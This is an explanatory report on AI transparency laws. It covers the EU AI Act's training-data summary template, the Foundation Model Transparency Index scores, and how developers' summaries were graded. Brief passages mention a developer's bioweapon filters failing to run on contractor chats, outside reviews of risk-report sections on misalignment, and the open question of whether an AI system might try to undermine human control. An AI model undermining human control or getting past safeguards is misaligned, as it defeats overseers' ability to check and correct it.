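# Transparency laws for AI developers and how far they reach into closed development

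## What AI developers withhold, and who a disclosure rule can make them tell

AI transparency laws require companies that build AI models to disclose information about those models that they would otherwise withhold. Most of these models are large language models, such as those behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. A developer trains one by adjusting the numbers in a network, called parameters or weights, until the network is good at predicting a very large body of text and other data. Further training shapes how the model answers and which tasks it can do. Only a few companies build frontier models, the most capable general models of their time, and until recently those companies decided largely on their own what to disclose about them.

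Legislators have started to make some disclosures mandatory. The European Union's AI Act has imposed disclosure duties on developers of general-purpose models since August 2025. Two California laws, AB 2013 on training data and SB 53 on frontier safety, took effect in January 2026. New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 take effect in January 2027.

### Closed development and downloadable weights

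Closed development means building AI models while keeping the data, methods, weights, test results or internal uses from outsiders. The degree varies, and a company may describe its safety tests at length but say nothing about its data. In everyday use, "closed" often means only that outsiders cannot download the model's weights and must use it through the developer's website or paid interface. Anyone can download the weights of an open-weight model, run it on their own machines and alter it.

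A developer can publish its model's weights and still practise closed development in most other respects. Anyone who has the weights can count the parameters, read off the network's design and test the model as they please. But they cannot learn from the weights which data went into training, which safety tests the developer ran before release, or what newer model its staff are using. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) covers sixteen notable open releases, none of which comes with the account of training data that the Open Source Initiative's definition requires. The report also describes a fuller release by a Swiss public consortium, which trained a national model on public supercomputers and published the weights, data and training code together.

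### What developers keep back

AI developers withhold six kinds of information: training data; the model's size, design and computing; full safety-test results; internal use; incidents; and effects after release.

*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) found that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic had disclosed neither the amount of training data behind their flagship models of that year (o3, Gemini 2.5 and Claude 4) nor its mix of languages and subjects. Of the thirteen companies in the study, only IBM named the sources of its licensed data, although the press had reported many licensing deals. Wan and colleagues attribute part of this silence to copyright litigation. A developer that lists its sources may be giving claimants evidence for their case, and Anthropic settled one copyright suit for $1.5 billion.

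Developers of frontier models also disclose little about size, design and computing. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026 and has not published how much computation went into it. Training computation is usually measured as the total number of FLOPs, or arithmetic operations on decimal numbers. Our World in Data, using figures from the research group Epoch AI, gives an outside estimate for Astra of about 9.4 × 10^26 FLOPs, the highest for any model. Ritchie (2026), in *AI leaders say they want to be transparent*, warns that such estimates can be off by a factor of 30, and that researchers have no estimate at all for almost every leading model of the past year. She wants the numbers because they bear on how fast AI can advance. The time needed to build chip factories and power supplies will hold progress back if it comes mainly from more computation, but progress will be much less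 constrained if it comes mainly from better know-how.

The leading companies publish a good deal about their safety testing, usually in a long document called a system card. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 reports, for instance, that the model could meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background make a known chemical or biological weapon, but that it falls short of replacing the rare experts needed to make a novel one. Readers get the conclusion and some of the results behind it, but outsiders mostly lack the means to repeat the tests. Wan and colleagues found that only IBM had released the code and prompts that would let others repeat its risk tests. Developers also withhold some findings entirely. In its risk report on an earlier model, Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic cut passages that it thought would help people misuse the model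 or would reveal commercially sensitive information.

Internal use is harder for outsiders to notice because there is no product to look at. In August 2026 Anthropic disclosed an unreleased model that it called Model 2. Axios, in *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026), reported that Anthropic's staff used it "heavily", alongside the released Mythos 5, for coding, agentic work and generating data, and that the company had no plans to release it. *Anthropic Risk Report* (Mowshowitz, 2026), a commentary on the same disclosure, gives scores of 50.3% for Mythos 5 and 62.8% for Model 2 on a measure of how far a model can stand in for Anthropic's own researchers. Anyone judging the state of AI from released products would have missed that improvement, and a legal duty that begins only at release would not require developers to disclose it.

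Incidents can stay inside a company for a long time. Anthropic runs filters that are meant to stop its models from helping anyone build a biological weapon. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that those filters failed to run on contractors' conversations from May 2025 until April 2026. The public learned of this from Anthropic's own risk report on 14 August 2026, about four months after the failure ended. The disclosure speaks fairly well of Anthropic, but the company could choose its timing and wording.

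After release, the developer holds most of the records of what people do with its model. None of the companies that Wan and colleagues studied gave detailed statistics on how much people used its flagship model, and Google earned none of the five points about usage of Gemini 2.5. Anthropic went further than other frontier developers by publishing an analysis of a million consumer conversations, and OpenAI published more than Anthropic on its products' effects on mental health. IBM and Writer, which sell to businesses, disclosed that they lacked much of this information because their customers hold it.

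Any disclosure rule is limited by what the developer itself knows. Anthropic wrote that it was less confident in its assessment of Model 2 than it had been in earlier reports, because its most concrete tests no longer registered increases in capability. A law could have required the company to publish every test result it had and still left readers unsure how capable the model was.

### The Foundation Model Transparency Index

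The Foundation Model Transparency Index gives a more systematic picture than the examples above, which come mostly from companies that disclosed something. Researchers at Stanford, Berkeley, Princeton and MIT have run it since 2023. ("Foundation model" is their term for a general model that others can build products on.) The Index has 100 yes-or-no indicators worth one point each: 34 on what goes into a model, such as data and computing, 30 on the model itself, and 36 on its use and oversight after release. Companies earn points for disclosing, for example, the amount of computation in the final training run, the five largest sources of licensed data, and their whistleblower policy.

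For the 2025 edition, Wan and colleagues approached 23 companies and scored 13. Seven wrote reports on their own disclosures. The researchers prepared reports for six more that had not taken part but seemed too important to leave out, searching public documents by hand and then with an AI agent to catch what they had missed. Two people independently scored each of the 1,300 company-indicator pairs, agreeing on 89.4% and settling the other 138 by discussion. Each company then saw its draft score and could object or disclose more, which raised the average by nearly ten points to a final 40.69 out of 100.

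| Company | Model scored | Weights downloadable? | Who wrote up the disclosures | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IBM | Granite 3.3 | yes | company | 95 |
| Writer | Palmyra X5 | no | company | 72 |
| AI21 Labs | Jamba 1.6 | yes | company | 66 |
| Anthropic | Claude 4 | no | researchers | 46 |
| Google | Gemini 2.5 | no | company | 41 |
| Amazon | Nova Premier | no | company | 39 |
| OpenAI | o3 | no | company | 35 |
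| DeepSeek | DeepSeek-R1 | yes | researchers | 32 |
| Meta | Llama 4 | yes | company | 31 |
| Alibaba | Qwen 3 | yes | researchers | 26 |
| Mistral | Mistral Medium 3 | no | researchers | 18 |
| Midjourney | Midjourney V7 | no | researchers | 14 |
| xAI | Grok 3 | no | researchers | 14 |

The table shows that releasing a model's weights is different from being open about its development. The two are somewhat connected, since the five companies with downloadable flagship models average 50 and the other eight about 35. But Writer ranks second without releasing its weights, and DeepSeek, Meta and Alibaba are all in the bottom half despite releasing theirs.

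Companies disclosed least about the properties of their training data, earning an average of 15% of the available points. The next lowest averages were 25% for usage data, 26% for computing, 29% for the model's impact and 31% for data acquisition. OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI each earned at most 3 of the 34 points for what goes into a model, and Mistral and Midjourney earned none. Scores were far higher for acceptable-use policies and release details (69% each), which customers need to know and which protect the company in a dispute.

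IBM's score of 95 shows that a company can answer nearly everything on the list and stay in business. It is weaker evidence that a frontier developer could do the same with as little harm to its business. IBM put the total cost of its Granite 3 8B model at $10 million, and Writer put its own at $7–8 million, which are small sums in this industry. Both firms also sell to businesses that may ask about data and risk before they sign. Wan and colleagues observe that developers disclose least about the models that, by outside estimates, took the most computation. A company also earns a point for making a statement, which doesn't guarantee that the statement is true. It can even earn one by explaining that it lacks the information and naming whoever has it.

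The average score in Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) was about 40, down from 58 in 2024, but the two editions differ too much for the drop to show a collapse in openness. Only 9 of the 100 indicators stayed the same; 55 were new, and the researchers made the other 36 by reworking, splitting or merging older ones. They also deliberately made several indicators harder. In 2024 a company could earn a point for any clear description of several capabilities, however incomplete, whereas in 2025 it had to list the capabilities it had specifically trained for. Without the four companies scored for the first time (DeepSeek, Alibaba, xAI and Midjourney), the 2025 average is about 49. The share of companies that agreed to send in a report also fell from 74% to 30%, according to the paper, and companies that write their own reports tend to score higher.

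Some of the fall is real. AI21 Labs published its training computation, energy use and carbon emissions in 2024 but not in 2025. Nobody can tell from the averages how much of the remaining drop reflects developers' behaviour and how much reflects the new test.

The December 2025 edition is still the newest on the Stanford group's site. Wan and colleagues republished it in 2026 in the journal *Transactions on Machine Learning Research*. It scores the flagship models of May 2025, before the European duties began and well before regulators could fine anyone for ignoring them, so it is best read as a baseline for what companies disclosed when almost nothing required them to.

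### Four questions to ask of a disclosure rule

Two transparency laws can have very little in common, so comparing them means asking what each requires developers to disclose, to whom, and in what detail, and who checks the disclosures.

A law can require a developer to disclose any of the six kinds of information above, but disclosing one kind does not substitute for disclosing another. If a law makes a developer publish a complete list of its training sources, for example, readers still learn nothing about internal use.

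A company can disclose information publicly, for anyone to read, or confidentially, to only a regulator, an auditor or a business customer. It can use the same document for both. Anthropic blacked out parts of the public version of its *2025 pilot risk report* (2025). According to the report, an internal review team and METR, an outside group that evaluates frontier models, saw the full text and commented on whether the cuts were appropriate. Ritchie believes that a handful of regulators may also already know training computation figures that the public does not.

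Confidential rules can require companies to disclose more than public ones can, because a company can tell a regulator things that would help a rival or an attacker if published. But researchers, journalists and customers then learn nothing directly and depend on what the regulator does with the information. Ajeya Cotra, who writes on AI risk, argues for publication in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026). She argues that the science is immature, with no settled methods for telling whether a powerful AI system might try to undermine human control, and that companies do not yet make safety claims in a form anyone could cleanly confirm or refute. If so, a regulator reviewing the evidence alone has no agreed standard to apply, and wider scrutiny might help develop one. This argument is strongest for test results and reasoning about risk, and weaker for material such as a technical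 description of how to get past a model's safeguards.

The usefulness of a disclosure often depends on its detail. A list of the largest datasets with their sizes tells readers more than "We train on publicly available data." Developers tend to defend vagueness on security grounds, and sometimes they are right, but the Index includes a case where a middle course between vagueness and full disclosure worked. Eight of the 13 companies described their measures against theft of model weights in enough detail to earn the point, including Anthropic and Google, which had both cited security when declining to disclose other information.

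Someone also has to check whether the statement is true and complete, and at present outside checking depends a good deal on the goodwill of the company under review. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) reviewed one section of Anthropic's August 2026 risk report for METR. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, they state that they worked solely from Anthropic's internal version of the report, and that Anthropic could have vetoed their review or redacted any part of it. Anthropic did neither. Reviewers in such a position can still be blunt. In *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026), METR wrote that Anthropic's February report did not adequately support its conclusion, in part because a survey with a small sample and poorly framed questions was weak evidence of the overall risk. Anthropic has since announced, in *Measurements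 for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, that it plans to embed outside evaluators with access comparable to that of its own risk staff. That would be a large improvement, but the access would be voluntary, so Anthropic could withdraw it.

### Training computation as a legal threshold

Legislators also have to decide which developers a rule covers, and they mostly assign the heaviest duties by the amount of computation used in training. The EU presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk, its term for large-scale risk from the most capable models, if training took more than 10^25 FLOP, though the European AI Office can exempt a model above that threshold or include one below it. The state laws on frontier safety start at 10^26 FLOP and reserve most of their duties for large frontier developers, those with more than $500 million in annual revenue. Computation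 is an imperfect proxy for capability, but a developer can calculate it before the model exists, when its capabilities are still unknown.

A common rule of thumb gives the total:

training FLOP ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

A token is a fragment of text, typically a short word or part of a longer one. The 6 comes from the way training works. As each token passes through the network, every parameter takes part in one multiplication and one addition, which makes 2 operations. Working out how to correct the parameters afterwards costs about twice as much again, another 4. (Some models switch on only part of the network for each token, and then only the active parameters count.)

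A hypothetical model with 4 × 10^11 parameters, trained on 1.5 × 10^13 tokens, would use 6 × (4 × 10^11) × (1.5 × 10^13) = 3.6 × 10^25 FLOP, which is above the European threshold and below the Californian one. A larger model with 10^12 parameters and 2 × 10^13 tokens would use 1.2 × 10^26 FLOP, which is above both. Our World in Data reports that the computation used to train notable models has grown about 4.3-fold a year since 2010. At that pace, it grows tenfold, the gap between the two thresholds, in only about nineteen months.

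The developer can do this calculation easily, but an outsider needs the number of parameters and the number of tokens, and for most frontier models both are secret. An outsider can also estimate training compute from the hardware. For example, 20,000 chips that can each perform 10^15 operations a second, kept 40% busy for 60 days, would come to about 4.1 × 10^25 FLOP (these figures are also invented). Epoch AI makes calculations of this kind from chip-hours when no reported figure exists, according to the description of its method in Our World in Data's *Notable AI models*. But chip counts and training times are usually secret too. DeepSeek is an exception among the better-known developers, having disclosed its hardware and the length of its final training run.

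Outsiders therefore have only estimates, and the errors in them can be larger than the gap between the thresholds. If the estimate for GPT-6 Astra were 30 times too high, the true total would be about 3 × 10^25, which is above the European threshold and below the Californian one. Nobody seriously doubts that OpenAI is a frontier developer. But if a smaller company near a threshold wrongly excluded itself, only its own staff and any regulator with the power to demand the numbers could show it.

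## The European Union's public summary of training data

Wan and colleagues found that AI companies disclose less about the properties of their training data than about anything else. Since 2 August 2025, the European Union has required anyone who puts a new general-purpose AI model on its market to publish a summary of the content used to train it.

### Article 53(1)(d) and recital 107

Article 53(1)(d) of the AI Act requires providers, meaning those who bring a model to market, to publish a "sufficiently detailed summary about the content used for training". They must use a template from the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises general-purpose models.

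The Act doesn't define "sufficiently detailed". The closest it comes is in recital 107, one of the introductory paragraphs that explain the Act's purposes. According to the recital, the summary should help copyright holders and others with legitimate interests enforce their rights under EU law, but it should also be "generally comprehensive in its scope instead of technically detailed" and take account of trade secrets.

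A novelist who wants to know whether a developer trained on her books needs a list of titles, but a developer that wants to protect its methods would rather not give one. The European Commission sided with developers on this point. Its *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025) states that a list of individual works would go beyond the "summary" that the Act calls for. The Commission also intended the summary for other readers, including people concerned about their personal data, researchers, businesses that build on a model and need to know how diverse its data is, and companies that suspect somebody trained a rival model on their own model's outputs.

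The summary must cover every stage of training, from initial training on huge amounts of text to later training that adjusts how the model answers. It does not have to cover documents that the model looks up while answering a question, unless the developer also uses them to train the model. Developers that release their models under open-source licences must also publish a summary, although the Act exempts them from some other duties.

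Developers must publish the summary by the day the model reaches the European market, both on their own website and wherever they distribute the model. If they later train the model on more data, they must update the summary every six months, or sooner if the change is significant. For models on the market before 2 August 2025, the deadline is 2 August 2027. Developers of these older models may leave gaps where they cannot recover the information with reasonable effort, but they must state and justify each gap. The European Commission's *General FAQ* confirms that developers must use the template, although signing the EU's Code of Practice is voluntary. Since 2 August 2026, the AI Office has been able to seek fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

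### The template, field by field

In the first part of the template, the developer identifies itself and its model, names any existing model it modified, and gives the date it last collected data. It also describes the languages in the data and, for each type of content, ticks one of three size bands.

| Content | Lowest band | Middle band | Highest band |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text | under 1 billion tokens | 1 billion to 10 trillion tokens | over 10 trillion tokens |
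| Images | under 1 million | 1 million to 1 billion | over 1 billion |
| Audio | under 10,000 hours | 10,000 to 1 million hours | over 1 million hours |
| Video | under 10,000 hours | 10,000 to 1 million hours | over 1 million hours |

These bands are very wide. The middle band for text spans a factor of 10,000, and the top band has no upper limit, so 15 trillion tokens and 100 trillion tokens are reported the same way. The top band does give outsiders a lower bound on training computation, but only if they know the number of parameters. For example, a model in this band might have 400 billion parameters and use all of them for every token. By the rule of thumb of six operations per parameter per token, its training would have taken at least 6 × (4 × 10^11) × 10^13 = 2.4 × 10^25 FLOP, provided the developer used each token at least once. That is above the EU's threshold for systemic risk.

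The second part of the template covers data sources, starting with public datasets, which are collections that a third party compiled and anyone can download for free. The developer must name and link to each large one, defined as a dataset that makes up more than 3% of all the public data of that type used in training. A developer that used 10 trillion tokens of public text would have to name every public text dataset above 300 billion tokens. At most 33 datasets of one type can exceed 3%, so these lists will always be short. Smaller datasets need only a general description. Developers must measure each dataset as a whole, so they can't avoid naming a large collection by splitting it into small pieces.

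Common Crawl, a free archive of web pages, counts as a public dataset, so a developer that takes its web text from there has to name the archive but not the websites in it. A developer that collects the same pages itself has to name many of the sites.

Developers state whether they used commercially licensed data and tick the types of content, but they don't have to name the licensors or give amounts. The Commission reasons that rightsholders already know about these deals because they or their representatives signed them. That is true of publishers, though perhaps less so of authors whose publishers signed for them. Developers must list the main private datasets they obtained in other ways only if their use of them is publicly known. If it isn't, a general description is enough.

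The most demanding fields concern web crawling, in which a program called a crawler visits websites and copies their pages. A developer that crawls the web, or pays someone else to do it, must give:

- the names and purposes of its crawlers, and the period of collection;
- how the crawlers behave, for example whether they respect paywalls and robots.txt, a file in which a website tells crawlers what they may copy;
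- the kinds of sites and content collected;
- the top 10% of all domain names (such as example.com), ranked by how much content the developer took from each.

A company that crawled a million domains would have to name 100,000 of them. Small and medium-sized companies may name the top 5% or 1,000 domains, whichever is fewer. The law firm WilmerHale points out in *European Commission Releases Mandatory Template for Public Disclosure of AI Training Data* that developers don't know whether to measure content by file size, tokens or something else. The choice could change the ranking a good deal, because a photo site has large files but little text.

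Ranking by size also favours the owners of big sites, so a national newspaper would probably be listed but an illustrator's personal website probably would not. For the unlisted 90%, the Commission recommends but does not require that developers tell rightsholders on request whether they scraped a particular site.

The developer states in the user data section whether it trained on people's conversations with its models, and whether it used data from its other products, such as email or social media. It describes those products but gives no amounts. In the section on synthetic data, meaning material that an AI model generated for training, the developer names any model on the market that it used. It must also give some information about other models it used, including its own unreleased ones. This is one of the few places where the template covers internal use. If a company used a model like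 Anthropic's Model 2 to generate data for a later product, the summary of that product should mention this, but wouldn't have to name the unreleased model. Another field covers all other data, such as books that the developer scanned and answers written by paid workers.

The last part of the template covers copyright opt-outs and illegal content. EU copyright law lets developers copy works for text and data mining unless the rightsholder has reserved the rights, for instance through a machine-readable notice on a website. Developers must describe how they detected and respected these reservations. They must also describe in general terms how they removed illegal material, such as images of child sexual abuse, terrorist content and unauthorised copies of protected works, but need not reveal internal business practices.

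### What the template leaves out

The Commission protected trade secrets mainly through its choice of fields for the form. Developers don't have to disclose the proportions of their sources, exact amounts of data, the names of licensors, or how they selected data to make the model more capable. Even a perfectly completed form would therefore teach a rival little about how to train a better model.

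In the first reactions to the template, some developers feared for their trade secrets and many rightsholders said it wouldn't help them enforce their rights, according to *EU AI Office publishes template for summarising GPAI training content* by Slaughter and May, another law firm.

Open Future, a European group that campaigns for the digital commons, had drafted a blueprint for the template. In *A Step Forward, But Not Far Enough*, the group credits the AI Office with adopting its categories of data sources and its view that every stage of training should count. But it objects that the AI Office replaced the blueprint's precise figures with broad ranges and reduced the detail. The objection seems right about size, because ranges this wide can barely distinguish one frontier model from another, and it is hard to see how an approximate token total would let a competitor copy anything.

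Open Future also doubts that the domain list would give away secrets. Its *5 + 3 + 3 = 0 transparency* (2025) argues that all the large developers train on more or less the same public material, so their lists of top domains would be nearly identical. If so, the lists would be worth little to competitors, who already have the same data, and fear of copyright suits would explain developers' reluctance to publish them better than competition does. Open Future's claim is a guess, and publishing the lists would test it.

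In *What Training Dataset Transparency Mandates Hide*, Orr (2026) makes a different criticism of both the European duty and California's similar one, arguing that knowing what is in a dataset doesn't tell anyone why the developer put it there. For example, Anthropic, Google and OpenAI all run crawlers, but outsiders don't know how these crawlers find new pages or which pages they collect first. Research on crawling suggests that such choices can favour older, well-linked, English-language sites run by institutions. On this view, a more detailed list would still omit decisions that people might want to contest. This is a good argument for adding questions to the template, but a less persuasive reason to care less about the contents, since a rightsholder needs to know whether a developer took her work before she can use the developer's reasons.

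### How the Dublin and Mozilla researchers grade a summary

The Commission published no method for judging whether a summary is good enough. Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz (2026) supplied one in *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models*. Blankvoort and Pandit work at the AI Accountability Lab at Trinity College Dublin, and Gahntz works at Mozilla, whose foundation funded the research.

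The researchers split the template into 242 checks, such as whether the provider's name is there and whether its contact details are. Each check belongs to one of six qualities. Clarity, completeness, consistency and correctness make up the transparency score. Accessibility and comprehension make up the usefulness score, which is meant to measure whether a reader could act on the information. An assessor gives each check 1, 0.5 or 0 and multiplies the result by a weight, so that important fields count for more. For example, if one question had a weight of 3 and another a weight of 1, a developer that fully answered the first and left the second blank would get 3 of 4 points, or 75%. The researchers then average the results for each quality, each section and finally the whole document, and convert the totals into grades from A+ to F.

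In January 2026 they could find only five documents to grade. Four were declared summaries, for Hugging Face's SmolLM3, the Swiss model Apertus, the Polish model Bielik and the image generator Bria 3.2. The fifth was a "data summary card" for Microsoft's Phi-4, which closely resembled the template but did not mention Article 53(1)(d). Apertus scored highest, with an A for transparency and an A+ for usefulness, and Phi-4 scored lowest, with a D and an F.

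| Part of the summary | Apertus | Phi-4 |
|---|---|---|
| Document as a whole | 87% | 87% |
| General information | 75% | 71% |
| Public datasets | 100% | 4% |
| Private datasets | 100% | 54% |
| Crawled data | 100% | 0% |
| User data | 100% | 0% |
| Synthetic and other data | 100% | 9% |
| Data processing | 100% | 52% |

Microsoft did about as well as the Swiss team on layout and general information, but far worse on where its data came from. When asked whether it had used public data, the company replied that it "follows all relevant laws and regulations pertaining to personal information". It left out the section on user data.

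Blankvoort and Pandit scored optional fields as if they were compulsory, to reward developers who went further than they had to, so a C doesn't show that a developer broke the law. One of them scored each document and the other checked the scores, which is a weaker safeguard than two people scoring independently. As with scores on the Foundation Model Transparency Index, a high grade doesn't show that the answers are true, and it doesn't always mean that readers learn much. Bria got a B+ and an A for a model trained only on licensed data, about which the template requires very little. Blankvoort and Pandit say they calculated the overall percentages as a plain average of the section scores, but the figures don't match. SmolLM3's usefulness comes out at about 70% that way, not the 86% they report. Small differences between grades probably mean little, but the gap between Apertus and Phi-4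 is far too large for these problems to matter.

### From five summaries to eighty

None of the five documents came from Anthropic, Google, OpenAI, Meta, Mistral or xAI, the companies the researchers had searched first. Some of these companies had written very briefly about their training data elsewhere, and Open Future quoted the full passages on GPT-5, Gemini 3 and Mistral's latest models. OpenAI released GPT-5 five days after the duty began and described its data in a single sentence, as including public information from the internet, information from third parties, and material from users, trainers and researchers.

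Open Future suspected that the companies were delaying, each waiting for another to publish first, because the AI Office could not penalise anyone until August 2026. In March, Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz (2026) made a similar charge in *How Big AI Developers are Skirting a Mandate for Training Data Transparency*. They added that if small open-source teams could fill in the form, well-funded laboratories could too.

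The timing of the summaries that followed fits the suspicion. OpenAI dated the first version of its *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-5.5* (2026) to 29 July and the first version of its *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-5.2* (2026) to 30 July, three or four days before enforcement began. By 7 August, Dublin's AI Accountability Lab had found 39 summaries and judged that 20 other models lacked one, as it reported in *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* (2026).

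The group keeps a running list online, the AI Accountability Lab's *GPAI Training Transparency*. On 2 December it listed 80 summaries, 64 of them graded and 16 awaiting grades, and 46 models without one. The number of summaries had doubled in four months, but the number of missing summaries grew just as fast because developers kept releasing models. The share of identified models with a summary was 66% in August and 63% in December. Microsoft accounts for 20 of the 80 summaries, many of them for small or old models in its Phi series.

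Google has the most models without a summary, with 14, followed by Anthropic with 6 and OpenAI and IBM with 4 each. The Dublin group found no summaries from IBM, which is surprising because the company ranked first in the Foundation Model Transparency Index. IBM seems to disclose a great deal about its data without using the EU's form.

The figure of 46 is less certain than the 80. The group calls its analysis preliminary, and whether a summary is missing can depend on how models are related. The group found a summary for GPT-5.6 Luna but none for its sibling, GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI may not owe a separate summary for Sol if it built Sol on Luna with no significant differences. At least one other entry looks doubtful, because Writer's Palmyra X5 was already that company's flagship in May 2025 and its deadline may well be August 2027. Kieran Maynard, who has built a dataset from the published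 summaries, thinks most of the absent companies are relying on this later deadline. That can't be the whole explanation, because the list of models without summaries includes Gemini 3.7 Flash and GPT-5.6 Sol, which are recent.

### GPT-6 Astra beside Apertus

The Dublin group gives the summary for GPT-6 Astra a C+ for transparency and a D+ for usefulness. The summary shared by Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 gets a C and a D+. The summary for Apertus gets an A and an A+. The Swiss consortium behind Apertus had already published its data.

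The two documents differ from the first fields on. OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026), dated 2 September, covers Astra "and all subsequent releases in the model lifecycle". The Swiss summary covers four named models, which come in two sizes, each with and without the further training that makes a model follow instructions. The Commission allows one summary to serve several models if the contents would be identical, but the developer must specify which models it covers. Readers can't tell from OpenAI's wording whether a given future release is covered. The wording also commits OpenAI in advance to describing data it may not yet have collected, which is easy to do when the description consists of wide bands and ticked boxes.

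Some summaries are easier to find than others. The Swiss team put its summary on Hugging Face, where people download the model. OpenAI lists its summaries on a help page about the AI Act, separate from its model documentation.

Apertus received full marks for public datasets, in both transparency and usefulness. A publisher can follow the links to those datasets and search them for its own pages. Developers of closed models tend to be much less exact. In August, AI Accountability Lab found that most providers name Common Crawl without saying which version they used. Common Crawl periodically releases new versions with different pages, so a publisher can't tell from the name alone whether a given article was in the training data.

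The contrast is greatest on crawled websites, although Apertus benefits here from how its makers built it. The assessors recorded no usefulness score for its crawled, private, user or synthetic data, which suggests the team had answered no to those questions and had no further fields to fill in. OpenAI runs a crawler and has to fill in all of those fields. No provider in the August review, including OpenAI, had listed the websites it crawled. The Astra summary came a month later, but its grades match those of OpenAI's summaries for GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.5 exactly, so the company's approach had probably not changed much.

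Kieran Maynard notes that the box for public datasets is ticked in every summary in the comparison, so it provides almost no information, whereas developers differ on crawling, licensing, synthetic data and user data. OpenAI discloses something of substance by answering yes on user data. Anyone who uses its products can learn from this that the company trains on such data, but not how much of it.

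Some of the gap between the grades therefore reflects how the two models were made. A developer with its own crawler, licensing deals and a large consumer product has more to report than one that works from public datasets. That should make its summary longer, but it doesn't explain why the list of domains is missing. Adobe's summary for its Firefly image generator earned a B+ for usefulness, and NVIDIA's summary for its Nemotron 3 models earned a B for transparency, so large companies can do better than OpenAI and Anthropic have.

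### Chinese developers

In August the Dublin group found only one summary from a Chinese company, MiniMax. The group thought this should particularly concern the AI Office, because press reports were comparing Moonshot's Kimi K3 with the larger American models. It also named DeepSeek, Alibaba, Baidu, Tencent, Xiaomi and Huawei as companies that had recently released models.

By 2 December the group had found eight summaries from four Chinese companies: four from ByteDance, two from MiniMax and one each from Tencent and DeepSeek. MiniMax M3 and Tencent's Hy3 both got C+ and C, slightly better than GPT-6 Astra. DeepSeek-V4 got D+ on both counts, one of the lowest results on the list, even though DeepSeek lets anyone download its weights. The group listed no summaries from Moonshot, Alibaba, Baidu, Xiaomi or Huawei, either as found or as judged missing. The count of 46 therefore leaves out some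 of the best-known Chinese models, whose developers would have to publish a summary for any new general-purpose model they place on the European market.

### The charge of box-ticking and the AI Office's response

The Dublin group concluded in August that most providers were trying to "box-tick their way out of actual compliance obligations". The average summary got about a C for transparency and between C− and D for usefulness.

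Its strongest evidence concerns fields that the template clearly requires but developers left empty. No provider had named the sites it crawled, and some, such as Mistral, hadn't named their crawlers either. A website owner who doesn't know a crawler's name can't easily block it. Reddit had sued Anthropic in 2025 for allegedly scraping its users' comments, but Anthropic's summary did not list the domains the company had scraped. xAI's summary for Grok did not mention removing child sexual abuse material, in a section that exists largely for that purpose.

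The group also objected to the wording. Microsoft wrote that it "may" use certain methods to filter illegal content, which leaves unclear whether it used them on this model. Google published one document for a family of models despite significant differences between them, while Anthropic and Mistral wrote separate documents, which often revealed such differences. Other complaints go beyond what the template requires. For example, the group noted that no summary mentions the data sources now at issue in lawsuits over AI training, although readers would find that information useful.

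The companies have said little about why they have not published summaries. When Euractiv, a news outlet that covers EU politics, asked why in January, Google and OpenAI said they were working to understand the requirements, and Mistral did not respond, according to Blankvoort and colleagues. Google and OpenAI's answer was more plausible then than it is now. The Commission had published the template only days before the duty began, and it still hasn't settled how to measure the top 10% of domains. But a company unsure how to rank its domains could choose a method, explain it and publish the list.

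The AI Office at first dealt with developers informally. Andreas Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents providers before the office, writes in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that its approach was very cooperative until August. The office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026. Two days later, Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* reported that the EU's regulators had asked more than 30 companies how they comply with European copyright rules. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, told Euractiv that the Commission had contacted developers that had not published the training-data form or had not answered its informal questions about copyright, but she did not name them.

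The AI Office may find it harder to act against companies that published a thin summary than against those that published nothing. It can check whether a developer has filled in the template correctly and demand corrections, so it could act on a missing list of domains without deciding what "sufficiently detailed" means. But the Commission has said the AI Office won't check whether a developer used any particular work. To find out, rightsholders must ask the developer or go to court.

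As a simpler improvement, the Dublin group's *Recommendations* (2026) suggests a central website, run by the AI Office, where developers would fill in the form online and anyone could read the results. The Commission said in July 2025 that it aimed to provide the template as an online form. Each developer still publishes its summary in its own format and place, and the Dublin group says it found several of them, including Google's and Anthropic's, more or less by accident.

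## What developers must tell the European AI Office in confidence

OpenAI has not published how much computation went into GPT-6 Astra, and the public summary of training data that the EU requires does not have to include it. But another part of the AI Act requires OpenAI to record the figure and give it to the AI Office on request. Under most of the Act's detailed disclosure duties, developers similarly keep files for regulators or send them reports, and the regulators must keep the contents confidential.

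### Technical documentation under Article 53

The consolidated law in the European Commission's *Article 53* requires two kinds of documentation besides the public summary. For each general-purpose model, a developer must keep technical documentation on training, testing and test results, and give it to the AI Office or national authorities on request. The developer must also supply a shorter set of information to business customers that intend to build the model into their own AI products.

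Annex XI to the Act lists the minimum contents of the regulators' file. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Annex XI* (the institute, a non-profit group that works on risks from AI, hosts a copy of the law), a developer must record:

- the model's architecture and number of parameters;
- its training methods and main design choices, with the reasons for them;
- the type, origin and amount of its data, and how the developer obtained, selected and cleaned it;
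- the computation and time that training took;
- the model's known or estimated energy consumption.

The public template leaves out much of this, including how developers selected their data. The annex limits the duty slightly by requiring the information only "as appropriate to the size and risk profile of the model".

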